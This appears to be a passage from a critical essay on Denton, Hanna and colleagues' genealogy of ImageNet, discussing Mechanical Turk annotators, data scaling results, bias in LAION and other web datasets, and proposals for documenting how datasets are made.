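Denton and colleagues' harshest claim is that Mechanical Turk dehumanized its workers. They say the platform made people anonymous and interchangeable, cut them off from the results of their work, and left them without "interpretive capabilities" in the task. They compare this to how domestic workers can become "nonpersons" in the homes they clean.

Pawloski's account supports much of this. She started in 2008, while on maternity leave, and spent several hours a day tagging photographs with as many keywords as she could think of. For a cloud, she might add "sky", "daylight" and "atmosphere". She does not say who the work was for, and it does not sound like ImageNet's yes-or-no task. The people who posted tasks used pseudonyms. They could refuse to pay for finished work, and she says they faced no consequences. She once said "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times in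 a day and had to guess who her client was.

The article describes Pawloski and her colleagues as isolated, but they went on to find each other on Reddit and Facebook and warn each other about bad requesters. In 2008, the student researchers Lily Irani and Six Silberman created Turkopticon, a site where workers could rate requesters. It later became a worker-led organization with a database of more than half a million reviews.

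This also weakens the article's explanation that it left out the annotators' side because texts by them are hard to find. Turkopticon began in the same year that ImageNet's team started hiring, and Denton and colleagues cite Irani and Silberman's paper about it. They could have searched Turkopticon for reviews of ImageNet's tasks. Perhaps there were none, or the team's account name would have been hard to identify, but they don't mention trying.

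Workers saw benefits in the job as well as exploitation. Pawloski turned to it full time in 2012, after losing her job, so that she could care for her son, who has special needs. In The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), she describes it as meaningful income with flexible hours. One of her favorite tasks was helping a model find brick kilns in satellite images, to track child labor. She also recalls content moderation work that exposed many workers to hundreds of disturbing images, including beheadings.

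Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, is less forgiving. Krystal Kauffman began working on Mechanical Turk in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home. Amazon and its supporters have argued that nobody was supposed to make a living on the platform, and others say that workers chose to accept low pay. She replies that she had "no meaningful choice". Li's charts miss cases like hers. Even if most workers had other jobs, some depended on this one, and a requester could not tell from the charts which kind of worker had taken a task.

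### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon's only stated reason for closing Mechanical Turk in September 2026 was an unspecified "assessment". The Next Web reports that the platform had been shrinking for years as work moved to competitors such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific. A 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland found that up to 46 percent of its workers were using AI models to do their tasks. Li and Deng had hired people on Mechanical Turk to avoid machine labeling, but a team that did the same in 2023 might have received machine-made answers without knowing it.

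Many workers learned of the closure from each other. According to Kauffman, only a fraction of them saw the banner Amazon put up in late August, and Amazon followed with a bulk email on August 27, about a month before the closure. In the email, Amazon thanked the workers for "helping shape the crowdsourcing space" and asked them to update their payment information.

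## Larger datasets after ImageNet and research on accountability

According to *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*, the need for more data became "axiomatic" among machine learning researchers in the years after AlexNet. As evidence, Denton, Hanna and colleagues cite JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, and a series of datasets modeled on ImageNet, which they call "ImageNets of x". ShapeNet, for instance, contains three-dimensional models sorted by WordNet's categories, and MusicNet contains more than a million notes labeled with their exact timing.

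The imitations of ImageNet show that its format spread. They are weaker evidence of a drive for ever more data, since one of them, MusicNet, contains only 330 recordings. MusicNet's creators seem to have taken from ImageNet the idea that a field should have its own large labeled collection.

JFT-300M is better evidence, but the paper about it also contradicts part of the story. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) complained that the largest training set in computer vision had not grown in five years, while processors and models had. They hoped to persuade other researchers "to not undervalue the data". Many researchers already expected some benefit from much larger datasets, but Sun and colleagues thought the field was spending almost no time on data. That is hard to reconcile with the "thorough commitment to ever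 growing datasets" that Denton, Hanna and colleagues see between 2012 and 2017.

Their account holds up much better as a description of what came next. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that Google had expanded JFT to nearly 3 billion images. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) used 100 billion images with accompanying text.

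### What ten times more data buys

Google labeled JFT-300M with an algorithm instead of human annotators. The algorithm combined signals from web pages, the links between them and user feedback, and about 20 percent of its labels were wrong. For example, some pictures of tortoiseshell glasses were labeled "tortoise".

Sun and colleagues trained the same network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million of these images, and on all 300 million. They then adapted each trained network to other tasks, such as finding objects in a picture. The scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images:

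score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of images)

Here *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase. Going from 30 million to 300 million images raised the object detection score from 31.9 to 36.8, about five points. If the pattern continued, the next five points would take 3 billion images and the five after that 30 billion. Sun and colleagues called the improvements "modest" for exponential increases in data.

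Their tables also contain a result that favors careful labeling. A network trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet images scored 34.5 on the same test, better than the network trained on 30 million JFT images. The ImageNet network went through its images about 150 times and the JFT network only four times, so the two had a similar amount of training overall. Other differences between the datasets may have contributed, but the annotators' checking probably helped a great deal.

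The logarithmic result has a complication. Sun and colleagues compared networks after four passes through each subset, so a network with ten times as many images also got ten times as much training. Wang and colleagues avoided this by showing every model 100 billion examples in total. A model with only 1 billion different images saw each of them about 100 times. These are the results for their largest model, in percent:

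| Different images | Errors on ImageNet | Errors in guessing where a photo was taken | Preference for "male" over "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29.6 | 64.6 | 86.8 |
| 10 billion | 25.6 | 59.1 | 85.0 |
| 100 billion | 24.9 | 53.7 | 86.6 |

On ImageNet, the first tenfold increase in data removed four percentage points of error and the second less than one. On Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household items from around the world (middle column), each increase removed about five and a half points. Someone who looked only at ImageNet would have seen little reason to go beyond 10 billion images. The measured benefit of more data therefore depends on which benchmark a researcher chooses, which fits the article's view that benchmarks define what counts as progress.

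### Whether "ideological formation" is the right term

Denton, Hanna and colleagues define the ideological formation about data as the belief that accumulating more data makes scientific instruments better and more accurate. An obvious objection is that measurements support this belief. Researchers also tested it, which people don't usually do with an axiom, and sometimes found the opposite. An earlier team had found that detection scores stopped improving at 100 million Flickr photographs, and Sun and colleagues suggested that its networks had been too small to benefit.

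Denton, Hanna and colleagues accept that deep learning needs extensive data "to make the model work at all". They object to accumulating data "as an end in itself" and to the hope that ever larger and more diverse collections will eventually produce the "(mythical) unbiased dataset".

The first of these objections isn't very convincing. By the authors' own definition, people want data as a means of making instruments more accurate, and Sun and colleagues wanted it for the same reason. The objection about bias is much stronger, because a rising score on ImageNet or in object detection doesn't show whether a model treats people fairly.

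Their example is the 2020 argument between LeCun and Gebru, which started when an image model made Barack Obama and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez look white. LeCun blamed the training data, while Gebru pointed to broader criticisms of how people build and use such systems. Denton and colleagues worry that if the problem is a lack of data, only the companies that already have enormous collections can solve it, and only they will seem qualified to criticize. Later events give this some support. Google has not released JFT, and Wang and colleagues write that company policy prevents them from releasing their raw data or the code that processed it.

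### Whether more data cures bias

LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en are open collections of about 400 million and 2 billion captioned images from the web. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, and ran them through a program that detects hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The program flagged 0.298 percent of the LAION-400M sample and 0.344 percent of the LAION-2B-en sample.

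That is a relative increase of about 15 percent. The more cautious "nearly 12%" in their abstract compares the top of the first estimate's margin of error with the bottom of the second's. Both figures depend on a single program, which flagged violent sexual captions but also gave a high hatefulness score to a hostile political headline about immigrants and taxes. Birhane and colleagues ask others to repeat the study with different tools.

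They conclude that scale makes hateful content worse, but size alone can't explain the increase. If LAION's makers had drawn both collections at random from the same pages and used the same filter, the share of hateful captions would have been the same. Birhane and colleagues suspect that the larger collection drew on worse parts of the web. They also note that its makers had loosened a filter that checks whether a caption matches its image. It is unclear how much this would affect hateful captions, but it suggests how a push for size can lower standards. Even if the share had stayed constant, the larger collection would have had more hateful captions in total. By their estimates, the smaller collection has about 1.2 million and the larger one about 8 million.

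Wang and colleagues come closer to testing size alone, because their smaller datasets are random samples of the largest one. The last column of the table shows how often their model matched a random ImageNet picture with "male" rather than "female". This figure stayed close to 85 percent across all their models and dataset sizes. More data also did not weaken the models' associations between gender and occupations, such as "secretary" and "manager".

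Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, offer a likely explanation. They used software to find the people in LAION-400M and labeled about 200 million of them by apparent gender and by race or ethnicity. They also counted how often men and women appeared with particular words in the captions. A linear formula based on these counts predicted 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in models trained on the collection. If models learn these proportions, adding more data from the same web will leave the bias about the same.

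This partly supports LeCun, since the training data seems to account for much of the bias in these models. But it gives little support for accumulating more data, because new data would help only if it changed the proportions.

The study also exposes a difficulty for the article's critique. To measure bias across 400 million images, Girrbach and colleagues had to assign a race to people from their pictures, which is the kind of labeling that Denton, Hanna and colleagues distrust. Two human annotators who checked a sample agreed only moderately on race, with a score of 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that perceived race is largely subjective, but they accept these categories because they see no other way to trace the bias to its source. Without these categories, an auditor would have trouble showing that the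 collection links Black and Middle Eastern men with crime.

More data does seem to help with some failures that people also call bias. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models for reliance on misleading clues. In one test, the models had to recognize blond hair on men as well as women. In another, they had to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object could both point to the wrong answer. The researchers scored each model on the group of pictures where it did worst.

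Models trained on larger datasets tended to do better on both tests, with rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.41. The number of parameters made almost no difference on the car test. Filtering the data appeared to matter a lot. Models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7 percent on their worst group of car pictures, against 54.1 percent for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to "curation alone", which is too strong because the averages cover different model designs. But when they compared models that differed only in their training data, filtered and larger datasets still tended to give better results.

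Filtering also has drawbacks. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 5 billion pairs that an existing model scored as good matches, the models they trained did better on tests such as ImageNet but worse on tests of cultural diversity. A filter applies someone's decision about what counts as good data to billions of images, which is perhaps the best argument for asking the makers of a dataset to explain their choices.

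### Writing down how a dataset was made

Denton, Hanna and colleagues call for reflection at each stage of making a dataset, but they leave others to specify what the makers should write down. The best-known proposal is the datasheet, which Gebru and several colleagues introduced in 2018. A datasheet is published with a dataset and contains its makers' answers to standard questions about why they created it, what it contains and how they collected it. None of the article's five authors worked on the proposal.

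Three of them, Smart, Hanna and Denton, helped write a more demanding scheme at Google. It appeared about a year before the article. A team could fill in a datasheet after finishing the work, when it is tempting to make every decision look deliberate. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, want a document for each stage, as in software engineering:

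| Document | Questions for the makers |
|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Who needs this data, and for what? |
| Design document | Would an existing dataset do? What are we assuming? |
| Implementation diary | How did we carry out the design, and what went differently than planned? |
| Testing report | Does the dataset meet its requirements, and is it safe to use? |
| Maintenance plan | How will we find and fix errors and outdated data? |

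The first question directly challenges accumulating data for its own sake, because a team has to name a use before it starts collecting.

Such documents might have helped with ImageNet. In a testing report, its creators would have had to disclose that the 99.7 percent accuracy figure covered only mammals and vehicles, and that nobody had checked the categories for people. A maintenance plan might have led someone to review those categories before they had been public for almost a decade. The scheme also gives labelers a role in the implementation diary, so the annotators would have had a chance to report on their own work, although the diary's summary questions do not mention pay.

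The scheme would probably have done less about the assumptions that most concern Denton and colleagues. A team is supposed to list its assumptions in a design document, but it can list only the ones it notices. A team that believed anyone can see what a picture shows would have been unlikely to list that belief as a risk. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore give roles to reviewers, to testers who look for ways the dataset could cause harm, and to people who contest the data. They describe good documentation as necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

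They also see a vicious circle in which describing a dataset brings little credit in the field, so people describe it poorly, and the poor descriptions make the work look even less important.

Looking at more than fifteen texts helps show whether ImageNet's creators were typical. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021) studied what the makers of more than a hundred computer vision datasets had written about their datasets. They concluded that the makers valued efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over acknowledging their own standpoint, and work on models over work on data. This is good evidence that the attitudes described in the article were common in the field, but it isn't independent evidence, because the two studies share two authors, both rely on published documents, and this one came out only a month before the article.

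The influence of a few benchmarks, which Denton and colleagues had planned to study, is easier to measure. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports, using data from Papers With Code, a website that tracked published results, that the most popular 5 percent of computer vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95 percent combined. Among language datasets, the top 10 percent appeared in as many papers as the rest. Good documentation for a small number of datasets would therefore cover about half of all use, and a bad choice in one of them can affect a large part of the field.

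### The article's influence, and what companies disclose

By April 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had counted 155 citations of the article. A citation can be anything from a serious use of the method to a passing mention, so the count does not show how many researchers have written genealogies of their own.

The article's influence is also hard to separate from that of its authors' other work. Between July 2020 and September 2021, Denton and Hanna helped write at least six papers and essays on datasets, including the survey *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020). Datasheets and the scheme by Hutchinson and colleagues both predate the article, which cites them. Its contribution was to apply this group's ideas to the history of one dataset.

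Meanwhile, some of the largest datasets have become harder to examine. Birhane and colleagues accuse the papers that introduced the Google models ALIGN, Imagen and Parti of systematically concealing important details about their training data. Wang and colleagues say others could rebuild their collection from public web pages, but the web changes quickly. LAION-400M consists of links to images, and when Girrbach and colleagues downloaded it in September 2022, about a year after its release, they recovered only 90.7 percent of its image-text pairs.

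Lawmakers have begun to require some disclosure. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data publicly.

For now, dataset makers who share their data expose themselves to more criticism than those who don't. Researchers could count the hateful captions in LAION because anyone could download it. Similarly, Denton, Hanna and colleagues could criticize ImageNet in detail because its creators had explained so much about it. Google's researchers report that they examined how JFT-3B's labels relate to sensitive categories of people, but without the images, nobody outside the company can repeat their analysis.
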